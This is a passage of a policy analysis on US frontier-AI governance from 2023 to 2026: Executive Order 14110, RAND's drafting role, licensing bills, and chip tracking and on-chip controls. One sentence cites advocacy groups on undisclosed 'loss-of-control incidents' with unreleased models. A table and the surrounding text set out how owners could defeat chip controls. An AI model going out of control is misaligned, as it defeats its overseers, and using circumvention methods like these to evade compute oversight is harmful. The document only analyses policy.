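The order came much closer to the tracking half of idea 4. It required developers to report planned training, so officials could learn of a run before it began. The default threshold refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but a duty to report plans would mean little if it began only after training. The natural reading is that developers had to report plans for a run of that size.

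The order's threshold was also lower than Muehlhauser's example of $1 billion of compute. The 29-day run above uses about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million to $280 million at an assumed rental price of $2 to $4 per chip-hour. The order would therefore have covered more models than a $1 billion threshold, while requiring less of their developers.

Muehlhauser proposed idea 4 mainly to show the government who was developing dangerous models and to give it more control over their spread, but reports serve only the first purpose.

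### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

The evidence of a link between Open Philanthropy and the order concerns RAND. Open Philanthropy made two gifts to RAND in 2023 as part of its AI program, and Muehlhauser recommended both. In April it gave $5.5 million for a technology policy training program and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. In October it gave $10.5 million for the same two purposes, RAND's graduate school, and a new center for research on China, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

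A third gift, in May, was for biosecurity, and a different staff member recommended it. Open Philanthropy once listed it at $14 million, but Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Biosecurity Policy* lists it at $16.5 million.

Reported totals differ, partly because they count different gifts. Senator Ted Cruz's figure of $16 million is the sum of the two AI gifts. In December 2023, Politico reported "more than $15 million." DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), which summarizes Politico's article, says the money was for both AI and biosecurity. If that is correct, Politico's figure was probably April's $5.5 million plus a $10 million payment for biosecurity.

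Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which draws on tax filings, lists 2023 payments from Good Ventures of $10 million, $10.5 million, $5.5 million and about $0.7 million, for a total of $26.7 million. The $25 million figure in The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* may be a rough version of this total, although no combination of the payments equals exactly $25 million. The three gifts at their latest published amounts add up to $32.5 million.

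Most of this money has little bearing on the order. The October gift came in the month Biden signed the order, too late to have paid for much of the drafting, and the biosecurity gift came from a separate program. RAND president Jason Matheny could spend the remaining $5.5 million, given in April, as he chose, and the purposes he chose do not include work on an executive order. Open Philanthropy cited Matheny's earlier work in government and at CSET, and RAND's ability to use the money well, as its reasons for the April gift.

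### RAND's part in the drafting

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND researchers had been "a driving force" behind the order's reporting requirements. The passage is reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023). Politico's evidence came from an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to a summary by Best of AI. The article named Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, among those involved.

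The researcher objected that RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key provisions, when it could have just helped the White House carry out the administration's own priorities. In a passage quoted by Liberty Nation, the researcher said this made RAND an "influence operation". The distinction also matters for tracing how ideas entered government, because an organization that only turns an existing plan into legal language may contribute little beyond the wording.

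RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday acknowledged that staff had helped draft the order, according to CryptoRank, and said that sharing research and expertise with policymakers was part of RAND's mission. At a staff meeting that October, one employee had worried that the connection with Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for rigor and objectivity.

Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, gave more detail in a letter to Matheny on September 13, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing Politico, he wrote that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. He added that, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had spoken of RAND's help with the drafting.

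Cruz complained that RAND's spokesman later played this down by describing the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. But that description supports the researcher's main point, because it means some of the proposals came from RAND.

The link between RAND, a grantee, and the order counts as documented because the accounts name RAND and two of the people involved, and RAND confirmed that it took part. The accounts do not establish which sentences RAND wrote, or whether the White House had decided to require reports before RAND sent its drafts.

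### Cruz's claim about the six recommendations

Cruz also argued that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Alstott, a RAND official, presented them to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, about six weeks before Biden signed the order. The table compares the recommendations with section 4, which also contains the order's rules on synthetic DNA.

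| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 did | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips should be reported, have adequate cybersecurity and check who is running very large computations | Required reports on clusters about ten times larger, and proposed identity checks and reports for foreign cloud customers only | In part |
| 2. Developers of frontier models should have to maintain good security, perhaps above 10^26 operations | Used the same threshold, but only required developers to describe their security | In part |
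| 3. Frontier models should undergo independent assessment, and the unsafe ones could be held back | Required developers to submit the results of red-team tests | Very little |
| 4. Companies and government should have a safe harbor for sharing safety and security problems | Created no safe harbor | No |
| 5. Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines should have to check who their customers are | Encouraged customer screening, and told agencies to make it a condition of research funding | In part |
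| 6. Synthetic genetic material above a certain length should be screened for its potential to cause disease | Encouraged screening and attached the same funding condition, with no set length | In part |

Section 4 of the order addressed five of the six subjects but adopted none of the recommendations in full. Cruz was wrong about the fourth recommendation and greatly overstated the third, the one closest to a license. Wherever Alstott wanted a binding safety or security standard, the order called for only a report, guidance or a condition on funding. One likely reason is that a president cannot create new regulatory powers by executive order.

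The two texts still overlap considerably. Both contain the figure of 10^26 operations, which Muehlhauser had not used. This supports reports that RAND helped with the drafting, though Alstott could also have been repeating a number already under discussion in the White House.

Some of Cruz's other claims were inaccurate. He described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing an AI model or even considering one. The default threshold was 10^26 operations, which Alstott had told the Senate was several times more than anyone had yet used for an AI system, so it would have covered few models at first, if any.

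Cruz had a stronger case about conflicts of interest. Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, while RAND was helping the government write rules that could apply to Anthropic. Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role in detail and name everyone who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. A full reply would answer many of the questions that press accounts leave open.

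### Whether the ideas came from the list

Alstott's testimony matches the 2023 list poorly. His recommendations on clusters, security and assessment resemble ideas 3, 5 and 6, and his safe harbor somewhat resembles idea 9, but the list contains nothing about gene synthesis, the subject of his last two recommendations. Alstott wrote that he was building on Matheny's earlier testimony to Congress, and he did not cite Muehlhauser.

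RAND's staff also had their own contacts in government. Alstott had worked on technology policy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. Matheny had held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. The White House could have consulted them for their expertise and experience regardless of who funded RAND.

While there, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan, who ran a program on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, to help shape the administration's AI policy, according to documents released in 2026 and described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and other institutions. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month.

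The newspaper presented this as a possible conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's funding and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and pointed out that President Trump had also used the act to hire AI experts. The newspaper cautioned that ties to CSET did not mean the think tank or its donors were dictating anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

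These documents contain little information about the list. Matheny left the White House ten months before Muehlhauser published it. The newspaper credits Buchanan mainly with the restriction on exports of advanced chips to China, and Muehlhauser had deliberately left such controls off his list.

The case for the list's influence therefore rests on Muehlhauser's position. He published ideas 3 and 4 in April 2023, and in the same month Open Philanthropy made a gift on his recommendation to RAND, which later helped draft a weaker version of them. Muehlhauser and Matheny could have discussed the ideas, but they could equally have taken them from the same earlier proposals. Influence could also have run the other way, because Matheny was the founding director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy had funded since 2019. The accounts of the drafting do not show that RAND used the list.

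### The proposed rule and the revocation

The Commerce Department spent most of a year trying to turn section 4.2 into a permanent rule. On September 11, 2024, its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Mondaq, the rule would have been added to the existing regulations for industry surveys under the Defense Production Act.

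Every quarter, developers and cluster owners would have reported on their plans for the next six months, and the bureau would then have sent them further questions. The law firm Akin explained the details in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but it raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted large clusters with slower links.

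The public had until October 11 to comment, according to FR Tracker's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The bureau did not finish the rule before Biden left office.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That month he also signed an order telling senior officials to end his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced AI models (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). In an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quoted in his letter, two RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn Executive Order 14110 and recommended that Congress consider more permanent legislation.

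### Federal reporting since the revocation

The Trump administration later returned to some oversight of frontier models, but on a voluntary basis. By May 2026 it was considering a review of advanced models because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Fortune (2026). Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a weaker version on June 2. It imposed no new mandatory regulations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

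The June order told agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release frontier models widely (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). The government would have up to 30 days to examine a model for national security risks. Under section 4.2, Biden had wanted to know about training runs much earlier in a model's development, while companies were still planning them.

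An administration official said the framework was complete by August 1, but the government did not publish it. On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked the Bureau of Industry and Security for the full text (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026). When the White House announced another order and an accord with AI companies on September 29, Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

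The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that even the range of models it covered was unclear. It may use a compute threshold or include questions for developers about their clusters, but outsiders cannot check.

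## Licenses to develop frontier models

The license in Muehlhauser's idea 4 would let the government decide whether a developer may train or release a model. Executive Order 14110 and the Trump administration's voluntary framework both left that decision to the developer. Congress has never passed a licensing law. Two senators proposed one in September 2023, but most later proposals would require less. On December 3, 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

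### What a license would involve

Muehlhauser wanted developers to need a license to develop a frontier model, so they would have to apply before training began. He did not say which agency would issue the license, what an applicant would have to prove, or when the agency could refuse or revoke it. Ideas 5 and 6 suggest two likely conditions, strict security and strict safety tests.

A government could instead require permission later, before a company uses a new model internally or before it releases the model to customers. Before training there is no model to test, so officials can judge only the developer's security, plans and record. Before release they can test the finished model, but by then someone could have stolen the weights, and employees may have been running the model for months. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026),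 advocacy groups wrote that companies had not been fully open about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models".

Requiring a license for internal use would let officials test a finished model before employees rely on it. But the rule would be hard to write because engineers test a model partly by using it.

Revoking a license is easiest when customers reach the model through an API, because the developer can switch it off. If the developer has published the weights, people who downloaded them can keep running the model. An agency would therefore have reason to be stricter about allowing developers to publish weights.

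A developer that needs a license also has to wait if officials do nothing, even when the cause is a backlog and the model is harmless. Congress could set a deadline after which an application would count as approved, but an understaffed agency would then approve some models that nobody had examined.

### Alstott's proposal and the hearings of 2023

On April 19, 2023, two days after Muehlhauser's post, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar established. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The licenses would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems, a purpose similar to the one Muehlhauser had given for idea 4.

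Alstott told the recipients that the document was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday confirmed the contents of the email and said Alstott had asked for privacy because the document was not yet final.

Alstott is unlikely to have taken the idea from the list. He could hardly have written a detailed proposal and shown it to 40 people in the two days after the post appeared, so he had almost certainly begun earlier. Muehlhauser wrote that experts had started to draft details for most of his ideas, and Alstott may have been one of them. Hiday said Open Philanthropy's money did not influence RAND's recommendations.

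A month later, on May 16, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman also endorsed licensing. He told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke the license. That week, the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity wrote in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* that licensing was one of the leading proposals at the hearing and had drawn interest from both senators and witnesses.

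Two other supporters of licensing worked at organizations that Open Philanthropy funded. RAND president Jason Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Paul Scharre of CNAS also advocated it, and Open Philanthropy had made a grant specifically for his research in 2020, three years before the list. Neither man is known to have drawn on the list.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

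In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law, with licensing as its first item. The law would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to get a license from an independent oversight body.

To keep its license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control the quality of its data and report harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit companies that applied. The senators also wanted to make AI companies liable for harms and to restrict exports of advanced models.

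The framework's text matches idea 4 and parts of ideas 1, 6, 10 and 11. The senators also included smaller models with sensitive uses, whereas Muehlhauser wanted licenses only for frontier models.

The evidence for a link is weaker. Alstott's email shows that a RAND employee took a licensing proposal to congressional staff, but the public accounts do not name the 40 staffers or connect any of them with the framework. Blumenthal's office also had a Horizon fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. A spokesperson would not tell Politico whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and said the senator made his own decisions.

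A simpler possibility is that Blumenthal and Hawley took the idea from Altman's testimony, without seeing Alstott's proposal or Muehlhauser's post. Altman recommended a licensing agency at a hearing of the subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired, and Hawley was its senior Republican.

After Alstott and other witnesses testified in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott's recommendations that day did not go as far as a license.

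### The charge of favoring large firms

Many critics of licensing thought it would protect the companies that already led the field. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who also objected to the focus on existential risk, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she said. She expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be among those that benefited.

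Both companies had ties to Open Philanthropy beyond Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and Muehlhauser's seat on its board. In 2016, Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. The following year, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, which the foundation describes as a grant for safety work. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, who runs Anthropic.

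Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, similarly argued that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would put the current leaders in the best position. He summarized what groups aligned with Open Philanthropy were telling lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you."

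Americans for Prosperity, a group on the political right, reached the same conclusion. It argued that licenses would help China catch up and would give Altman a "regulatory moat", with compliance costs that would keep out competitors. It objected to licenses for AI products in general, a much wider category than frontier models.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for frontier models would create "unique hurdles and costs specifically for companies that already have ...", but not for start-ups and independent researchers, because they build less dangerous systems. He also denied that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees.

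Levine was right about companies far below the threshold, which would not need a license. His reply is less convincing for a company that wants to catch up with the leaders, because it has to cross the threshold. Suppose a license costs $20 million per model in staff time, tests and delay. That adds 2% to the cost of a training run that uses $1 billion of compute, Muehlhauser's example. It adds 7% to 14% to the cost of a run at the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 executive order, which would have been roughly $140 million to $280 million. An established company can also pay for the license out of its revenue, while a new one has to raise the money from investors.

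The percentage would grow over time if the threshold stayed at a fixed number of operations. If chips became four times cheaper to use, the $1 billion run would cost $250 million, and the same license would add 8%. More companies could then afford a run of that size, and all of them would need a license. Congress could raise the threshold as costs fell, but a model just below the new threshold might be as dangerous as models that previously needed a license.

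Levine's reply also depends on the rule covering only frontier models. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would also have required licenses for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, and small companies build those systems too. Raji's objection therefore applies more strongly to the framework than to idea 4.

The leading companies disagreed about licenses. Altman wanted them, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed them because the policy "looks like picking winners". Anthropic was the company with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, so Clark's public rejection of one of Muehlhauser's ideas makes it harder to argue that the foundation and the company were working together for licenses. It does not answer Raji's criticism, since a license could protect Anthropic even if Anthropic had not asked for it.

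### Whether an agency could run the system

Raji also worked with Guha, Lawrence and colleagues on *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), a legal study of the practical problems. It examined licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing, and found difficulties common to all four. Congress would have to decide which part of government should enforce the rules and how to stop their scope from growing. Regulators would also need standards for qualities such as safety, on which technical experts had not agreed.

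The lack of standards is a particular problem for licensing. An agency that only collects reports doesn't have to decide how safe a model must be, but a licensing agency has to approve or refuse the model. Without a clear standard, it may refuse harmless models, approve dangerous ones or rely on the developer's own judgment. Relying on developers would also make it easier for large companies to shape the rules, which was part of the critics' concern.

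The number of applications would depend on what counts as a new model. If four companies each finished three frontier models a year, an agency would have 12 applications to review. If every substantial update needed its own license, the same companies could submit hundreds. Congress could exempt small changes, but developers can sometimes give an existing model dangerous new abilities with little additional training.

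Supporters of licensing point out that the government already regulates other products this way. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argued for a mandatory process to decide whether frontier models are safe to release, citing the long American history of regulating products that can affect health and safety. The comparison shows that Congress can require approval before sale. It is less helpful for setting standards, because AI has no test as authoritative as the clinical trials that drug regulators can rely on.

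### The move away from licenses

By the end of 2023, licensing had already lost ground. The executive order that RAND helped draft required reporting but not permission, and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework did not become law. On December 19, 2024, Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616), a frontier AI bill that Berger and Oehlsen later praised (U.S. Senate, 2024). That Congress ended two weeks after the bill was introduced, and Romney retired.

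Blumenthal and Hawley changed their approach in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department test models above a compute threshold before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The 2023 framework had required a license, but the bill instead made participation in the mandatory tests the main condition for release. This was closer to idea 6 (testing requirements) than to idea 4 (licensing).

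Anthropic asked for less than that. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose how they tested them and publish plans for reducing risks before release. That position was consistent with Clark's opposition to licenses two years earlier.

Even groups that wanted strong regulation often did not ask for a license. The signatories of ARI's September 2026 letter, including the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, asked for binding government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits and continued freedom for states to go further. They called these the minimum they expected from a federal law. Binding standards could lead to something like a license only if a developer had to show that it met them before release.

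### Approval without a licensing law

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration in effect approved the release of a frontier model, although the president's June order had disclaimed mandatory licensing. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once, but at the government's request it started with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said this formalized government approval for the release of frontier models and questioned how voluntary OpenAI's cooperation had been.

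An informal arrangement like this has some of the effects of a license without the usual rules. A licensing statute can set a standard for approval, a deadline for a decision and a right to appeal. OpenAI had none of these guarantees, and the public could not know what the government had checked.

Some legal experts therefore saw legislation as protecting companies as well as the public. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, criticized the use of "potentially legally questionable authorities" not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the affected company. It wanted Congress to fix the problem as soon as possible. The case for a licensing law was different in 2023, when the alternative was to leave the decision to the developer.

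### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block models without requiring every developer to ask for permission. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) recounted the terms, which Reuters had reported from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

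The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Two years earlier, Cruz had attacked RAND for its part in an order that required only reports. He was now helping to write a bill that could stop a product from reaching the market, though he said his concern was catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. By October 9 the negotiators seemed far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

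Anthropic was also circulating a bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a government license. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

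Anthropic's draft is some evidence against the theory that the leading companies wanted licenses to keep out competitors. Given the chance to write the law it preferred, the company chose one that would make it hard for the government to stop anyone's model, including its own. The draft does not show that Anthropic acted against its own interest, because a company can still benefit from a weak federal law, for example if that law replaces stricter state laws.

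### The MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, had called for legislation before he introduced the MONITOR Act. In September, he supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted to make this mandatory for all of them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, many of them in his state. In his press release, which Targeted News Service carried on December 3, he promised oversight of the "most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development".

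The bill would require developers to get a license before releasing advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluations and could block dangerous models. Independent verification organizations, not government staff, would evaluate the models. The bill would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues thought it would in effect turn the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

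The text of the MONITOR Act only partly matches idea 4, because it requires approval for release, not development. A company could therefore finish a dangerous model and leave it open to theft or internal misuse before it needed approval. Two rival House proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, also include a Commerce Department regulator that could block models, but Hashim and colleagues describe only Schiff's bill as a full licensing regime.

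There is no documented link between the bill and the 2023 list. Schiff did not name the experts who had advised him, and by December 2026 he could have found the idea in Altman's testimony, the Blumenthal-Hawley framework or the administration's handling of GPT-5.6.

The table shows what a developer with a new frontier model would have to do under each proposal, and what would happen if officials thought the model was unsafe.

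| Proposal | What the developer must do | If officials think the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Idea 4, April 2023 | Get a license before developing the model | They refuse the license, and the developer cannot train the model |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Get a license from an independent body, test the model before deployment and report incidents | The body can deny the license |
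| Senate draft, September 2026 | Design the model with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, without asking for permission | They block the release, and the developer can sue |
| Anthropic's bill, October 2026 | Nothing that requires the government's permission | They must first show a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Go through an independent evaluation and get approval before release | They withhold approval |

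The 2026 proposals would differ most in uncertain cases. Suppose tests suggest a 5% chance that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the MONITOR Act, officials could withhold approval while they learned more. Under the Senate draft, officials would have to block the model and then perhaps defend that decision in court. Under Anthropic's bill, they would have to persuade a judge before stopping the release, and a 5% chance of a future attack might not count as imminent.

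In the same example, a license would needlessly delay customers' access in the 19 cases out of 20 where the model could not have helped anyone make such a weapon. Someone who expects a mistake to kill many thousands of people will accept those delays, but someone who thinks the tests exaggerate the danger will prefer a rule that requires the government to prove the model is dangerous.

Schiff introduced his bill a month before the congressional session ended, so he will probably have to introduce it again in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support this one, and it had no Republican sponsor in December. If President Trump vetoed it, an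 override would take two thirds of each chamber, which is up to 31 more votes than the Democrats will have in the House and up to 11 more in the Senate.

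## Tracking chips and building controls into them

On-chip controls (idea 2) and chip tracking (the first half of idea 3) would make a license easier to enforce. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that could lead to both, but its main aim was to keep American chips out of China. Muehlhauser wanted the government to be able to oversee dangerous training anywhere, including in the US.

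### Registers and on-chip controls

The government could track chips without changing them. Each advanced chip has a serial number, so the government could keep a register of owners and locations and send inspectors to check a random sample. If a company has registered 1,000 chips and secretly resold 100 of them, and inspectors pick 30 serial numbers at random, the chance that the company can produce all 30 chips is about 0.9^30, or 4%. But inspections take staff, and foreign governments may refuse to admit American inspectors.

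On-chip controls could do some of this work remotely, and some would go well beyond tracking.

| Control | How a manufacturer could add it | How an owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Verify location | Firmware, if the chip already holds a secret key | Extract the key, or keep the chip offline |
| Report use | Firmware for simple records, new silicon for records that are hard to alter | Install altered firmware, or disguise one large training run as many small jobs |
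| Limit connections between chips | Firmware for a weak limit, new silicon for a strong one | Remove the limit, or use training methods that exchange less data |
| Disable the chip | Firmware for a basic version, new silicon for a secure one | Restore older firmware, or steal the key that authorizes chips to run |

A firmware update is the quicker route. Nvidia's H100 and its successors already contain a unique key with which each chip can prove its identity, so the company could add a location check to chips already in data centers. But owners would have to install the update, and a smuggler has no reason to. Owners may also find a way around the check. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. It then mistakenly released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by 2022 outside programmers had bypassed it on most of the others.

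Designers could give new chips a counter that only moves forward, so that the chip rejects older firmware, or packaging that destroys the key if someone opens it. A well-equipped laboratory might still extract the key from one chip, but it would have to repeat the work for every other chip. However, a new design takes years to reach the market and does not change chips already sold.

Reports on how chips are used are the most directly relevant to dangerous training. A month before Muehlhauser's post, Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights while training it. Inspectors would later check the snapshots against a record of the training run supplied by the developer.

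The RAND paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) describes a "fixed set" design to limit connections between chips. Each chip would exchange data at full speed with an approved group of chips, but only slowly with others. The owner of a small cluster could use it normally but would struggle to combine it with other clusters to train a frontier model.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Open Philanthropy grantee CNAS, describes a way to disable chips without a remote command. Each chip would store an operating license that its owner would have to renew. A smuggled chip would stop working properly when its license ran out, even if it was offline. The license would apply to individual chips, unlike the power switch that Muehlhauser suggested for whole data centers.

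### Checking location by signal delay

Legislators have shown the most interest in location checks. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne explained one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. The chip cannot prepare its answer in advance because the number is random, and no other computer can answer for it without the key.

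Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If a chip's reply to a server takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out the Chinese mainland and the island of Hainan, which are more than 1,900 km away.

The result is only an upper limit on the distance, because cables take indirect routes, and network equipment and the signature add delays. If these used up 6 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip would be only 400 km away. A single server can't locate the chip within the circle, but several servers in different places could narrow down its position.

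Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is but never closer, so the method is hard to cheat. Suppose smugglers move a chip to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer in its place. The computer lacks the key, so it has to forward the number to the chip and wait. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so the round trip by fiber takes at least 26 milliseconds.

Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip with a direct radio link could reply within 10 milliseconds from up to 1,500 km away. A reply within that time to a server in Singapore would still show that the chip is not in China. But if the server is only 150 km from the Chinese border, the reply would have to arrive within 1 millisecond to rule out China, which leaves little or no time to compute a signature.

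A fast reply proves where the chip was at that moment, provided nobody has extracted its key. A slow reply may be due to network congestion, and a chip that does not reply may be switched off, so officials would still have to investigate before concluding that a chip had been smuggled. A fast reply also does not show who is using the chip or for what. A Chinese company could be training a model on it over the internet.

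### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced it in the House. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced chips. The following month, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. In July the Trump administration recommended in *America's AI Action Plan* that officials explore location verification to keep chips out of "countries of concern", but the plan did not require chipmakers to do anything.

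The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Commerce would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and one example is "periodic on-site audits or inventories".

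Commerce could therefore carry out the act through audits, without adding anything to the chips. That would match the tracking half of idea 3 but not idea 2. Rehman, who has no legal training, also pointed out that periodic inspections are not necessarily random or unannounced. This is a serious gap, because a company with enough warning could bring its missing chips back for the inspection.

The research made such a law easier to write, but the researchers are not known to have drafted the act, and there is no documented link between the act and the 2023 list. One of the House sponsors, Democrat Bill Foster, is a physicist who designed chips before he entered Congress, so he could have reached the idea without help from a think tank.

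### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches in chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared them with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave US officials a way to read private messages and turned out to have security flaws. His argument is strong against remote disabling, since anyone who stole the keys could shut down data centers around the world. It is weaker against a location check, in which the chip only responds to a query, although the software could still have flaws.

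Customers may also not want Nvidia or the US government to know where their chips are. But a delay check only shows that a chip is somewhere within a large circle, and exporters already have to tell the government where a shipment is going. Reports on how chips are used would intrude much more, because they could reveal when a company was training a new model.

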